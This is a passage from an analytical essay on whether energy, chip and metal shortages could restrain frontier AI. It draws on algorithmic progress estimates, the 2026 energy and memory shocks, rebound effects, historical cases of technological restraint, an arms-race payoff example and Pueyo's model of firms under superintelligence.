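For almost everyone else, the loss would be catastrophic. Factories would close, irrigation pumps would stand idle for much of the day, and governments would ration power. AI companies would lose customers and therefore much of the revenue that pays for new data centers. People might have to give up AI video and most office agents. But a few developers could still train and run very capable models, which may be enough for AI to become dangerously powerful.

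AI developers could also afford the electricity. At $100 per megawatt-hour, power for the run on Blackwell chips would cost about $5.6 million, and at ten times that price it would cost $56 million. The largest technology companies together spent more than $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025, and the IEA expected that spending to rise 75 percent in 2026. A fertilizer plant or an aluminum smelter would have to shut down at electricity prices that an AI developer could easily pay. Kirsten Stade's worry that the "tech oligarchs" will get first claim on the remaining energy is therefore economically sound. A government could overrule the market, but it would then be choosing to restrain AI.

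The effect of a shortage also depends on when and where it occurs. A data center can lose power even if the country has enough on average. Long interruptions would slow training, although developers can save a run's progress and resume it later. Some developers are already building their own power supply. The IEA estimates that on-site gas plants could provide 15 to 27 gigawatts for data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. These plants are expensive because a data center that relies on one has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it needs. They would also shut down if their gas supply were cut off.

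Frontier AI training would stop if every country with advanced AI lost nearly all its electricity for a long time. If the supply fell by half, or even by 90 percent, there would still physically be more than enough electricity for training. It is much less certain that the rest of the AI industry could survive such a fall.

### Getting the same ability from less compute

Algorithmic progress would also counteract a shortage. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), which puts many AI tests on one scale to compare models from different years, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers who lost half their compute would be able to match their previous models' ability in ln 2 / ln 6 = 0.39 years, or under five months.

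Researchers made such progress in 2017 and 2018, when they replaced the LSTM, an older design for language models, with the Transformer (unrelated to the electrical equipment of the same name). They made more in 2022, when they corrected a mistake about how to divide compute between making a model larger and training it on more text. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses both changes and notes that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute.

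Estimates of the overall rate vary widely. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a figure ten times Ho's. A commenter objected that the result depends on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. Without those two models, the commenter expected a figure close to earlier estimates. Sixfold therefore seems safer to use.

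Anthropic's disclosure also suggests that better algorithms matter a great deal. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of AI's recent gains in ability, and that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models took. Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish said that progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs grow little, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

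One objection is that researchers need compute to find better methods. Kaplan himself called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress. It concludes that slower growth in compute would slow, in proportion, the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. The model rules out runaway improvement through software alone, so anyone who thinks that is possible will think the model underestimates AI progress.

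Some methods also show their value only at scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the Transformer gives a gain of 10 to 50 times in large models, and that some scale-dependent improvements did nothing in small experiments or made results worse. A laboratory with only a few chips might therefore test the next important idea and discard it. But Barnett (2025), a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examined 36 innovations behind two recent models and estimated that researchers could have developed about half of them with no more than eight H100 chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of those models, DeepSeek-V3, while American export controls limited its access to the best chips. Epoch AI reports that the model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, about 4 percent of the H100 total in the table above.

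How long developers would take to regain their old level of ability depends heavily on the size of the cut. The next table shows these recovery times, assuming progress was sixfold a year before the cut. In the first column of results, losing compute does not slow the search for better methods. In the second, the pace of progress falls with the square root of compute, and in the third it falls in direct proportion to compute.

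| Compute lost | Pace unaffected | Square root | In proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 months | 7 months | 9 months |
| 90% | 15 months | 4 years | 13 years |
| 99% | 2.6 years | 26 years | 257 years |

The objection hardly matters if developers lose half their compute, since they recover within a year in every case, but it determines the outcome if they lose 99 percent. Forced loss would therefore restrain AI only if the cut in compute were very deep and discovery depended strongly on compute. The calculation also leaves out the growth in compute that the shortage prevents, so even after regaining its old level, AI would be less advanced than it would have been without the shortage.

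### Chip factories and the economy behind them

An involuntary loss of supply is much more plausible for chips than for electricity. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the leading AI chips, and three companies make nearly all of the fast memory those chips use. Nobody could quickly replace any of these companies. An energy shortage could also disrupt TSMC, because Taiwan imports more than 90 percent of its energy.

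A leading chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and needs steady power, extremely pure water, and chemicals and spare parts from many countries. Its owner can recover the cost only by selling enormous numbers of chips, which requires many people who can afford phones and computers and many businesses that can afford servers. If the world economy shrank for ten years, the next generation of factories might not be worth building, even if power were plentiful. Trade and credit could fail well before the electricity supply did. This is the best argument for forced loss because it requires only a long depression or a breakdown in trade, either of which could plausibly result from a shortage of oil or food.

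AI also depends on skilled people. A frontier company's research staff is small enough for even a poor country to support. Chip engineers are harder to replace because they learn much of their craft on the job, in only a few places. If those places closed, that expertise would be hard to rebuild.

Money could run short much earlier. The IEA points out that data center investment has outgrown the technology companies' own funds, so construction now depends on lenders and investors. A recession could therefore halt new projects within months. It would have less effect on data centers already paid for, because their owners will keep running them as long as revenue exceeds operating costs.

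Depletion in the strict sense applies to metals. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, noted that computing relies on elements that are becoming scarcer. Manufacturers put tiny amounts of them in billions of devices. Recovering them takes an enormous amount of energy, a point Pueyo takes from Ugo Bardi. A shortage could therefore limit how many intelligent machines people build.

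Pueyo did not think a resource shortage would necessarily limit how capable the machines become. He compared them to an ecosystem that has reached its environmental limits, where total growth stagnates or declines but the species that take over often process more information than those they replace. An economy short of metals might likewise build fewer machines but make each one more capable. The analogy proves nothing about chips, but the hopeful argument that a shortage would restrain AI does have a gap. Expensive metals would drive cheap gadgets off the market first, while a frontier developer needs thousands or perhaps hundreds of thousands of chips, not billions.

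Water shortages work similarly but are more local. A data center in a dry region can often switch to a cooling system that uses less water and more electricity, and a company can build the next one elsewhere. Chip factories are harder to move. During Taiwan's severe drought of 2021, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland, while TSMC trucked in water and kept its factories running.

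Suppose nobody could make another advanced chip. The existing ones would still work. If a quarter of them failed each year, 24 percent would be left after five years. If methods improved only twofold a year, a third of Ho's rate, the surviving chips could then do 7.6 times as much as the original stock could with the old methods. Methods would have to improve by only a third each year to offset the failures.

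This calculation optimistically assumes that developers could still get power supplies, network cables and cooling parts, and that research would continue while the economy fell apart. Even so, it shows why AI would not end as soon as chipmaking did. To stop AI, the collapse would also have to damage the existing data centers, or last until their chips wore out without researchers finding much better methods first.

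### The oil shock and the memory shortage of 2026

Two real shortages tested some of this in 2026. Conflict in the Middle East effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which ships carry much of the Gulf's oil and gas. The IEA called this the "largest energy shock in history" (Evans, 2026, *IEA: 'Largest energy shock in history' is 'turbocharging' electrification*). The shock was still going on in December.

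The world temporarily lost nearly 20 percent of its supply of liquefied natural gas. In the second quarter, wholesale electricity cost over 30 percent more in the European Union and Japan than a year earlier. In the United States, where most frontier companies are based, the price hardly changed. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on imported gas and could not afford the higher prices, introduced fuel-saving measures that reduced their electricity use. At midyear, the IEA still forecast that world electricity demand would grow by 3.6 percent in 2026, faster than in 2025, partly because of data centers.

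Developers also kept building data centers. Late in the year, Industrial Info Resources was tracking $160 billion of American data center projects that developers planned to start in the fourth quarter despite campaigns to halt or ban them, according to the page for its *IEA Report*. Evans notes that the IEA's main energy scenarios had changed little since the previous year.

The shock is only a partial test, because it never caused a shortage of electricity in the United States. Other fuels and new gas projects in North America made up for some of the loss. An equally large disruption to American gas would have affected AI more. But the largest oil crisis on record mainly hurt people in poorer countries, who had the least to do with building AI, which is a reason to doubt that an oil crisis would stop AI development.

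Its indirect effects may be more important. Evans reports that many governments have responded by promoting electric vehicles, heat pumps and domestic power. The IEA's *Impacts of Middle East conflict set to reshape energy investment plans* (2026) describes a similar turn toward domestic resources among investors. The new equipment has to connect to a grid, so AI companies may face more competition for transformers and cables, although the same spending could eventually lead manufacturers to expand.

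The memory shortage affected AI more directly. An AI processor is of little use without the fast memory that sits next to it and supplies it with data. The IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Its slides *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) list memory among the bottlenecks holding up data centers, along with gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, transmission lines and the advanced packaging that joins chips together. Because of such bottlenecks, the agency considers the fastest near-term growth in data centers less likely than before.

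Scarcity did slow AI down, in the sense that companies would have built more without it. *AI scaling*, a page of research by Epoch AI, estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. Even so, the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. AI companies are short of compute mainly because they want so much more of it.

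AI demand caused much of the memory shortage, so it is not a case of depletion. The shortage can also affect other users, because manufacturers that switch production lines to AI memory make less of the ordinary memory that phones and computers need. A company that sells cheap phones can hardly outbid an AI developer for the same production capacity.

### Whether scarce oil would favor human workers

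Some peak oil writers expected energy shortages to reverse automation, because employers with less fuel for machines would go back to human labor. Stuart Staniford, the computer scientist who ranked peak oil below the singularity in 2010, thought this did not follow. He used the example of a company deciding whether to replace its security guards with robots.

Expensive oil gives a company no particular reason to keep a human guard instead of a robot. The guard drives a pickup truck to work and, if paid well enough, may fly across the country for a family event, while the robot needs a little electricity and no oil. The company will choose whichever does the job better for the money. If the guard loses the job and can no longer afford the truck or the flight, national oil consumption falls. Staniford added that switching to renewable power would not prevent automation either, because machines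 can be more efficient than people at turning sunlight into work.

His example leaves out the oil that miners, manufacturers and shippers use before the robot arrives, and the unemployed guard still needs food and heating. For AI that works through a computer, though, his argument is stronger now than when he made it. Such a system does not need a new body for each job, and the IEA estimates that energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Total consumption has still risen because people give AI more and harder work (a rebound effect). In a shortage, companies could drop the least valuable tasks and keep the ones that replace expensive employees.

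Pueyo saw more of a future for human labor. Human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, whereas most machines need materials that are being depleted. If intelligent machines became expensive enough, employers might still prefer people for work that doesn't require great physical or mental ability. But he expected AI to replace people in the jobs that demand the most thought, including senior management. Scarcity would then leave people doing the manual work while a few machines made the important decisions.

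## How societies have treated powerful technology when resources ran short

Even if a shortage left AI developers with enough electricity and chips, society could still restrain AI by choosing to use those resources for something else. Economists have measured how inventors and companies react to expensive resources, and governments have sometimes had to decide what to keep and what to drop. In past shortages, people usually rationed the scarce resource or found a way around it. They rarely gave up a powerful technology to conserve it, and rivalry between states makes that even harder.

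### Invention follows prices

In 1932 the British economist John Hicks suggested that when one input to production becomes relatively expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. Economists call this induced innovation. A high price makes it more profitable to save or replace the resource, so companies assign more people to finding ways to do this. *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices* (Popp, 2002) found this pattern in American patents from 1970 to 1994. Higher energy prices led to more energy-saving inventions, but so did better existing knowledge.

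In the working paper *Induced Innovation, Inventors, and the Energy Transition*, Dugoua and Gerarden (2023) measured how individual inventors responded to natural gas prices. They followed 110,454 people with patents on "clean" electricity, meaning renewable and nuclear power, and calculated the gas price for each one from the countries where the inventor's company filed its energy patents. Gas is hard to ship, so its price varies between regions. Fracking made it cheap in North America from 2009, but it stayed expensive elsewhere for years. This let the researchers compare inventors facing different prices while allowing for worldwide trends.

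One study found that a 10 percent rise in the natural gas price led the average inventor to produce about 5 percent more clean inventions. When only the price changes caused by fracking were used, the figure ranged from under 2 percent to nearly 10, depending on how patents were counted. The study also estimated that a lasting 54 percent price rise would increase clean patenting by about a quarter over ten years. About 70 percent of the extra patents would come from people already in the field, and inventors from outside energy hardly responded.

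A shortage of rare earths is more relevant to AI hardware. These 17 metals go into magnets, lasers and many electronic parts, and in 2009 China mined 98 percent of the world's supply. In 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72 percent, and prices rose 10- to 45-fold. Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues (2025), in *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains*, used a language model to identify patents that saved or replaced rare earths. Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed to the shortage produced 7.4 percent more of these patents. Daesung Electric, a Korean company, designed a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet and gave the price rise as its reason. The more exposed industries also increased their exports faster. The surge in patents ended after 2015, when China lifted the restrictions.

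On this evidence, expensive electricity would lead AI companies to look for chips and methods that use less of it, but would not give them much reason to drop AI. A patent is not a working substitute, however, and a 5 percent response to a 10 percent price rise does not guarantee that one arrives in time. Habit also slows the change. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, found that expensive fuel pushed carmakers toward electric and hybrid designs, but that a company's earlier inventions also shaped what it invented next.

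Induced innovation could slow AI by competing with it for researchers. Alfaro and colleagues' model suggests that research on rare earths came partly at the expense of other research, perhaps because the supply of inventors is limited. A severe energy shortage might likewise draw engineers away from AI, if energy companies could afford to hire them.

### Why saving energy can leave AI using more

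Suppose a company runs 100 million AI tasks a year on 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity, and its engineers then halve the electricity each task needs. If demand stayed the same, the company would save 50 GWh a year. But tasks are now cheaper, so customers ask for 150 million, and the company uses 75 GWh and saves only 25.

The rebound effect is the share of the expected saving that fails to appear:

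rebound = 1 − (actual saving ÷ expected saving)

The rebound here is 1 − 25/50, or 50 percent. If customers wanted 200 million tasks, the rebound would be 100 percent and the company would save nothing. When the rebound exceeds 100 percent, which economists call backfire, greater efficiency increases total use. In 1865, William Stanley Jevons described how better steam engines had made coal worth burning in more places, so Britain burned more of it.

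The size of the effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which demand rises when the price falls by 1 percent. The table is based on the assumption that halving the electricity a task uses also halves its price.

| Elasticity | Tasks (millions) | Electricity (GWh) | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 141 | 71 | 41% |
| 1 | 200 | 100 | 100% |
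| 1.2 | 230 | 115 | 130% |

*Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites a price elasticity of 1.2 for rented cloud computing in 2013 and one of about 0.5 from a more recent study. The first implies that efficiency gains increase total energy use, while the second implies that they reduce it. Neither is an estimate for AI. The assumption that price falls in proportion to energy use is also generous, because chips cost AI companies far more than power does. It fits software improvements better, since a model that needs half the computing also needs half the chips.

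Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021), in *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, reviewed 33 studies and concluded that rebound may erase more than half of the expected energy savings across whole economies. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, estimated American rebound at close to 100 percent, with the savings gone within about three years. The estimates he surveys range from 13 to 300 percent, so no single figure is very reliable.

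Computing used to be an encouraging exception. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues report in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) that the work done in data centers grew by 550 percent between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use grew by only about 6 percent. They think AI that reasons through problems step by step will break this pattern. People can watch only so much video, but a reasoning model gives better answers the more computing it gets, so developers can always use efficiency gains to make models reason more.

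Wiesner and colleagues therefore recommend taxes or firm caps on the energy AI uses. A cap prevents efficiency gains from increasing electricity use, but a society could ration AI's electricity strictly and still end up with dangerous AI. If the company in the example were limited to 100 GWh, doubling its efficiency would still let it run 200 million tasks. And if methods kept improving sixfold a year, the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the same computing would achieve 36 times as much after two years.

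### What governments gave up and what they kept

The cases below differ in what was scarce and in whether anyone gave up a powerful technology.

| Case | Scarce resource | What people gave up | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic bomb, 1942–45 | Copper, rubber, fuel, labor | Civilian goods | Fear that Germany would get the bomb first |
| French nuclear program, from 1974 | Oil | Most oil-fired electricity | Dependence on imports |
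| Austrian nuclear plant, 1978 | Oil | A finished reactor | Worries about safety, and party politics |
| Japanese forest rules, from the 1660s | Timber | Free use of woodland | Depletion |
| American supersonic airliner, 1971 | Public money | The airliner | Noise, pollution and cost |
| Japanese guns, 1600s | Nothing in particular | Some military use | Peace |

During the Second World War, Americans could not buy a new car, and the government rationed gasoline, tires and sugar. Copper was so short that the Mint made the 1943 penny out of steel. These shortages did not hold back the Manhattan Project, which got top priority for materials because the government feared that Germany was working on the same weapon. When the project's engineers needed thousands of tons of copper for the magnets that separated uranium, they borrowed more than 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury instead.

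In early 1974, France imported nearly all its oil and made about 40 percent of its electricity from it. The price of oil had roughly quadrupled in a few months. That March, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced a huge program of nuclear reactors without a vote in parliament. Many people thought the technology was dangerous, and a protester died at a demonstration against one reactor in 1977, but construction continued. By 1990, France got about three quarters of its electricity from nuclear power. The government accepted the risk because of the oil shortage, and might otherwise have moved more slowly.

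Austria, by contrast, rejected nuclear power in the same decade. In a 1978 referendum, 50.5 percent of voters voted against the country's first nuclear plant, which was already finished at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. Oil still cost several times what it had before 1973, so a society can evidently refuse a powerful technology while energy is expensive. But expensive oil was an argument for opening the plant. Voters worried about accidents and waste, and some wanted to hurt Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who had campaigned for it. Refusing was also easier because Austria's rivers supplied most of its electricity.

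Depletion itself led to restraint only in the Japanese forests. The Tokugawa shogunate, the military government that ruled Japan from 1603 to 1868, came to power during a building boom. The historian Conrad Totman writes in *The Green Archipelago* that loggers cut most of the accessible old forest within about a century, and soil from the bare slopes washed into the rivers. In 1666 the shogunate told people to stop digging up roots on those slopes and to plant seedlings. Regional lords closed forests and posted guards, and officials limited who could use large timbers. Later generations planted new forests on a large scale.

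This was real self-restraint, and it helped save the forests. But the rules protected the resource that was running out without requiring anyone to give up carpentry. The modern equivalent would be a limit on data centers' power or water use. Like the cap described above, it would restrain AI only indirectly. The Japanese rulers also controlled the land and faced no foreign competitor who would gain if they cut fewer trees.

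Congress stopped paying for the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, more than two years before the oil shock. Opponents objected to sonic booms, airport noise, possible damage to the atmosphere and the cost to taxpayers. The United States held back even though Britain and France went ahead with Concorde and the Soviet Union with the Tu-144. It lost little. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel per passenger, which made it even harder to sell after 1973, and only the British and French national airlines bought it. A government can easily give up a technology that loses its rivals money, but AI already has many paying customers.

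Japan's shogunate regulated guns but did not abolish them, though people often cite Japan as proof that a country can abandon a decisive weapon. Portuguese traders brought matchlocks in 1543, and Japanese armies were soon using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that the samurai then went back to the sword, partly because a peasant with a gun could kill a trained warrior. Historians now reject much of this account. Lords needed fewer new weapons once the civil wars ended, but they kept their arsenals. David Howell, a historian of Japan, has shown that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them against boar and deer. The need for new guns fell during a long peace under a strong government, and nothing suggests that Japan was short of iron or gunpowder.

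### Whether depletion has ever been the main cause

*Paths Untaken* (2022), a Verfassungsblog essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes many more cases of technologies that people delayed, dropped or never built. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on radiological weapons, which would have spread "death dust." Soviet officials cancelled an early national computer network. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military research agency, ended a ten-year effort to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing.

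Maas's explanations for technological restraint include treaties, fear of accidents, public pressure, bureaucratic infighting and cost. In England, inventors ignored mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. He attributes none of his examples to resource depletion. The closest is the nuclear-powered airplane, which was abandoned partly because of its cost.

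That is suggestive but far from conclusive. The essay gives only a sample, and Maas has said his full list has about 160 candidates, many of which still need a lot of analysis. He also looks for technologies that seemed strategically promising, so a town that stopped smelting iron when it ran out of charcoal would probably not appear. Some of his explanations are doubtful too. Besides the Tokugawa "firearms ban," he includes the electric cars of the 1900s, which he says lost out because drivers thought gasoline cars more masculine. Poor batteries surely mattered, and so did the cheap oil that followed the big Texas discoveries of 1901, in which case a plentiful resource helped to end a technology.

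Maas, however, reasonably argued that people probably underestimate how often states show restraint, because the weapons they built are better remembered than the ones they abandoned. He also said restraint was easier when a project had a long and uncertain path with nothing to sell along the way, when a single institution controlled it, and when the public disliked it. He thought these conditions were missing or weaker for AI.

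If resource depletion caused a long depression that wiped out the revenue from chatbots and coding tools, advanced AI would look more like the nuclear airplane, an expensive project with a distant payoff, and a government short of money might cancel it. This seems the most plausible way for depletion to contribute to deliberate restraint. Depletion would make a project easier to cancel, but someone would still need another reason to want to cancel it.

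### Losing complexity without choosing to

Societies can also lose technology without anyone deciding to give it up. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, adding officials, soldiers, specialists and infrastructure that take energy and other resources to maintain. The early additions bring large benefits. Later ones use more resources and achieve less, because people have already used the easy solutions. Eventually a society needs so much of its resources to maintain itself that it has no reserves, and a bad harvest or an invasion that it would once have survived brings it down.

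Tainter's main example is the western Roman Empire. Conquest paid for itself while Rome was seizing the treasure of rich neighbors. Once expansion stopped, the empire had to pay for its army and administration out of each year's harvests. Emperors covered the shortfall by putting less silver in the coins, and by about 270 the main silver coin was less than 5 percent silver. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them, and some farmers abandoned their land. Each step was a reasonable response to an immediate problem, and nobody intended the result. When the western empire collapsed, some of its people may have been better off because they no longer had to pay for it.

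Historians disagree about how well this explains Rome, whose eastern half survived for another thousand years, and returns on complexity are very hard to measure. But if Tainter is right, scarcity tends at first to make a government do more, hiring more planners and building more systems. AI would be an obvious next addition. The government is forced to give these up later, when it can no longer afford them.

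In later work Tainter described one large society that did simplify and survived. After losing its richest provinces to the Arab conquests of the seventh century, the Byzantine Empire cut its costs, and by his account it gave soldiers land in place of much of their pay. Its cities shrank and fewer people learned to read. Yet around 672, during this decline, Byzantine engineers introduced Greek fire, a burning liquid that ships sprayed at enemy fleets. Although the empire was cutting back elsewhere, it invested in its most frightening weapon because it had enemies at sea.

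Tainter thought that a state that simplifies while its neighbors stay strong risks conquest, so each has to keep up with the others, however many resources that takes. He concluded that modern states are so closely tied together that any future collapse would be global.

### Rivalry and outcomes nobody chose

Guive Assadi's argument in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* centers on competition. He uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farming fed more people per piece of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win when the two fought over land. The losers moved, died or took up farming. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease, so most people would probably not have voted for the change if a vote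 had been possible.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that give an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among states could achieve the same by agreement. If defense were much easier than attack, each society could ignore its rivals and live as it liked. He does not see how people could choose their future without at least one of these. As an illustration, if each condition has a one-in-three chance, assuming the others have failed, the chance of having none is (2/3)³, or about 30 percent. Assadi does not argue for any particular estimate.

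He admits that modern countries often do things that put them at a disadvantage. Many restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, for instance, though it is generally safer. But he suspects that this freedom depends partly on wealth. People far above subsistence can afford to act on their values, and they would be less able to if growth ended and incomes fell back toward subsistence. This is a problem for the hope that depletion will lead societies to choose restraint, since it would make them poorer just when they needed to turn down something useful. Austria could reject nuclear power more easily because its rivers provided hydropower.

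Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering in the far future, raised a similar worry in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* (2013). He argued that disasters such as pandemics or financial collapse would probably not kill everyone but would make war more likely. War speeds up technology, makes governments accept bigger risks to get it first and leaves them less willing to cooperate. In a world in turmoil, governments might therefore race to build whatever advanced AI they could get to work. As evidence, he cited the history of the atomic bomb. The Second World War led to the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers. The Cold War, India's conflicts with its neighbors and Israel's wars led to later programs.

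The list supports his claim that fear of war starts weapons programs. It says less about whether they finish, because most of the programs Maas counted ended without a bomb. Several governments gave up under pressure from allies who promised to protect them, as South Korea did in the 1970s. Tomasik also expected governments to build advanced AI or at least control it, whereas private companies lead the field today, although a war could change that quickly. (In 2015 he became less hopeful that preventing catastrophes would serve his own goal of reducing suffering, but his reason concerned extinction and not the link between war and AI.)

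Scarcity does not always lead to war either, and states that all suffer from it may cooperate instead. Japan attacked the United States and European colonies in 1941 partly because an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. The 1973 oil shock, by contrast, led oil-importing countries to found the International Energy Agency in 1974 and agree to hold reserves and share oil in an emergency.

### A two-country example

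Suppose two countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to build a dangerous AI system or hold back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In these good times, both do best if both hold back. Neither wants to build alone, because that would reduce its payoff from 4 to 3. But each wants to build if it expects the other to. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from building, so A should hold back if p is above one half.

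When resources run short, a country that had advanced AI to itself might find fuel faster, grow more food with less or win a fight over what remained. In this example, countries A and B each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both build, while a country that holds back alone gets 1. If scarcity raises the payoff from building alone from 3 to 5, each country does better by building whatever the other does, so both build and get 2 when they could have had 4. Milder scarcity also makes restraint harder. If the payoff from building alone rises only to 3.5, A has to be at least two-thirds sure that B will hold back before it does the same, up from one-half.

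Scarcity could also make AI more expensive to build. If that took 2 off every payoff from building, a lone builder would be back at 3 and two builders would get nothing. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the other country did. So the outcome depends on whether scarcity raises the prize for building AI more than the cost. Expensive electricity would hardly deter a government, but a breakdown in chip supply might.

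An agreement can also change the payoffs. If a country expected sanctions worth 2 for building alone, its payoff would fall from 5 back to 3, and two countries that trusted each other enough could again hold back.

### When states have held back together

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out CFCs and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. CFCs were cheap and useful in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, yet every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Assadi cites the campaign against them as an example of coordination without a world government.

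The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out CFCs, worked for several reasons. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and some of them could profit from selling substitutes. Members agreed not to trade CFCs with countries outside the treaty, which reduced the benefit of staying out, much like the sanctions in the example. Rich countries helped poorer ones pay for the change and gave them more time to make it. American officials also expected the benefits, mainly fewer skin cancers, to outweigh the costs even if the United States acted alone. Finally, scientists can detect cheating by measuring CFCs in the air. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one CFC, which researchers later traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell after the authorities cracked down.

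AI shares some of these features. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so governments can target controls at them, and large data centers are hard to hide. But nobody sells a safe substitute that offers a government the same military and economic advantages, and atmospheric measurements can't detect improvements in software. Governments short of money might also be less willing to pay others to comply.

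Inspection matters a great deal when a technology has military value. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but had no system for checking compliance. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret program for nearly two decades. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better, though not perfectly. As Assadi explains, the International Atomic Energy Agency helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds they are trying to build a bomb.

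Neither Montreal nor the weapons treaties began with a shortage. Assadi describes a small case that did involve a limited resource, the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers agreed to limit licenses and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for starting spots and moved along by one each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves, since any fisher would notice someone in his spot. As in the Japanese forests, though, the agreement protected the resource rather than restraining a powerful technology.

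The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 gives some support to the idea that shortages can lead countries to restrain a powerful technology. Battleships were the most powerful weapons of their day, and the First World War had left Britain and other powers with heavy debts. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to scrap many of their battleships, cancel others and build almost no new ones for ten years. Lack of money was one of the main reasons, along with fear of another arms race. Battleships also took years to build in shipyards that everyone could watch, so no country could secretly get far ahead.

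The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did not stop naval technology from advancing. The United States and Japan turned some of their unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed and which soon proved more dangerous than battleships. In 1934, during the Depression, Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. Its army had already seized Manchuria, partly for the coal, iron and farmland that Japan lacked at home.

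## Limits on AI proposed or adopted on environmental grounds

Limits on AI that governments adopt for environmental reasons could fail to restrain the most capable models. They mostly restrict electricity, water or buildings, and these models may keep improving within those limits or in places without them. The Washington treaty failed in a similar way when it limited battleships and navies built aircraft carriers instead. The fourth premise requires restraint to reach the most advanced AI everywhere. Ecological economists have proposed limits that might do this, but the ones governments have adopted are much narrower.

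### Pueyo's thought experiment

Pueyo, an ecologist in Barcelona, imagined superintelligence arriving in an economy where governments leave nearly everything to markets. He assumed engineers had already solved the technical problem of making AI pursue the goals they give it. He thought the outcome could still be very bad, because competition would determine firms' goals without anyone choosing them.

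Firms grow largely by reinvesting the earnings they keep. For all firms together, Pueyo writes these retained earnings as

RE = F_E(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F_E(R, L, K) | What firms produce from natural resources (R), labor (L) and capital (K, including intelligent machines), given the state of the environment (E) |
| w·L | Wages |
| i·K | Dividends and interest that firms pay to households |
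| δ·K | Depreciation, as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete |
| g | Taxes, minus what governments pay to firms |

Suppose firms produce 100, pay 50 in wages, 10 in dividends and interest and 15 in taxes, and lose 15 to depreciation. They keep 10. A firm that cuts any of these deductions can grow faster than its rivals, and over time such firms make up more of the economy. This can happen without any manager intending it, and Pueyo compares it to natural selection.

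He then asks what would happen to each term if neither politics nor technology held firms back. Machines might replace workers entirely. If people stayed competitive, wages would fall to what they need to survive and work, while AI-designed advertising kept them wanting to buy more. Firms that paid no dividends would outgrow those that did. Equipment might last longer, and governments competing for business would collect only the taxes firms agreed to pay. If wages fell to 10, dividends to zero, depreciation to 10 and taxes to 5, firms would keep 75 of every 100 they produced, and households would receive 10 instead of 60. Firms would then sell mainly to one another, and growth would serve no human purpose.

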